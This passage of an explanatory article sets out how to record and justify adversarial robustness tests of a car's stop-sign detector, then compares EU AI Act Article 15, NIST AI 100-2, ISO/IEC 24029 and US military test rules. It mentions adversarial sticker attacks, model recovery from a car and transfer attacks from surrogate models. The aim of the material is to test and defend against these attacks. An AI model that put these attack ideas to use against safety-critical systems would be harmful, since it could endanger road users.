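| Carry-over check | We rank ten sticker designs on public photographs and again on 200 pictures from the car's camera. If the best two on the photographs aren't among the best four on the camera's pictures, we choose from the camera's pictures instead. |
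| Test medium | We use images to choose two designs, then test the complete car on a closed track, because the tracker and brakes affect the result. Each design gets 60 approaches over several days. We also test unaltered signs and signs with blank stickers. The claim stands only if the car brakes in time on every approach with the designed stickers. |
| Findings that would overturn the choice | The car stops even when we remove the sign, so it must be using a map or something else. An update changes the detector, the tracker or the image size. Someone recovers the model from a car. The stickers work much better at night. Repair crews remove stickers within hours, or criminals start using another method. |

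The basic properties determine most of the test, including the speed, the distance and the need for a tracker. The 5% limit is instead a judgement about acceptable risk, which the manufacturer or a regulator should have to defend.

The number of approaches follows from that limit. If the true success rate were 5%, the chance of no successes in 60 independent attempts would be

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 4.6%

So a car that only just misses the standard would rarely pass with a given sticker, but a good car would often fail too. If the sticker's true success rate were 1%, the car would pass only about 55% of the time. Allowing up to two successes in 124 approaches gives about the same protection against passing a bad car, and the car with a 1% rate would pass about 87% of the time. The evaluator has to choose between these rules before the first approach. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent,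 which is why the record specifies spreading them over several days.

The record is much more useful if it lists the findings that would overturn the choice of scenarios. A reader who learns of a software update two years later can then tell that the result no longer applies, without repeating the analysis.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the closest legal requirement to such a record. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its environment, and must resist outsiders who try to exploit weaknesses to change how the system behaves. Where appropriate, protection must include measures against adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed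 to make the model err.

This description doesn't require the change to be small, so it seems to include a sticker on a sign. It's less clear whether it includes a bag over the sign, because a bag doesn't exploit anything particular to the model. But a car that responds badly to the bag might still fall short of the duty to handle faults in the environment.

Article 15 doesn't specify which attacks to test, how strong they must be, or what success rate is acceptable. It requires the provider to state the system's accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use, but it doesn't require the provider to publish attack success rates. It also tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and is intended to inform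 the standards and benchmarks that will supply the missing detail. Until those exist, a written justification like the one above could help a provider argue that its level of protection is appropriate, but it wouldn't prove compliance.

The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to the car's camera. Article 2 of the Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, and the Commission only has to take requirements such as Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

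### Voluntary guidance and military tests

NIST's AI 100-2 is a voluntary guide that classifies attacks by features such as the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The definitions of white-box and black-box attacks used earlier come from its 2025 edition. An evaluator can use the guide to write the attacker entry in standard terms and to check for missing kinds of attack, but it doesn't prescribe a set of scenarios or a pass mark.

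ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, is also voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods for proving that a network behaves correctly for every input within a stated range. Within that range, such a proof would be better than any number of tests. But someone still has to choose the range, and it is hard to define one that includes every sticker a person might print. Assion and colleagues also noted in 2019 that these proofs didn't yet work for tasks as complex as object detection.

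The US military also has a binding rule, though it covers weapons, not passenger cars. DoD Directive 3000.09, as quoted in the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), makes the Pentagon's director of operational testing responsible for evaluating autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons under that office's oversight. The director must judge whether testing took place "in realistic operational conditions, including potential adversary action". The directive goes further than Article 15 by calling for realistic tests, but it doesn't specify which adversary or which actions to include.

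In non-binding advice to the US Air Force, the National Academies say that benchmark datasets are inadequate for simulating operational attacks, and that defences designed for known attacks don't work against new ones. They recommend research on both known and new attacks, and close cooperation between testers and red teams, groups that look for weaknesses as an enemy would.

It also finds that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against the Air Force's protected systems, but the same chapter warns that such attacks may transfer from a more accessible model. An evaluator who leaves out white-box attacks should therefore record separate reasons for believing that the enemy can't get the model and that a surrogate wouldn't be good enough.
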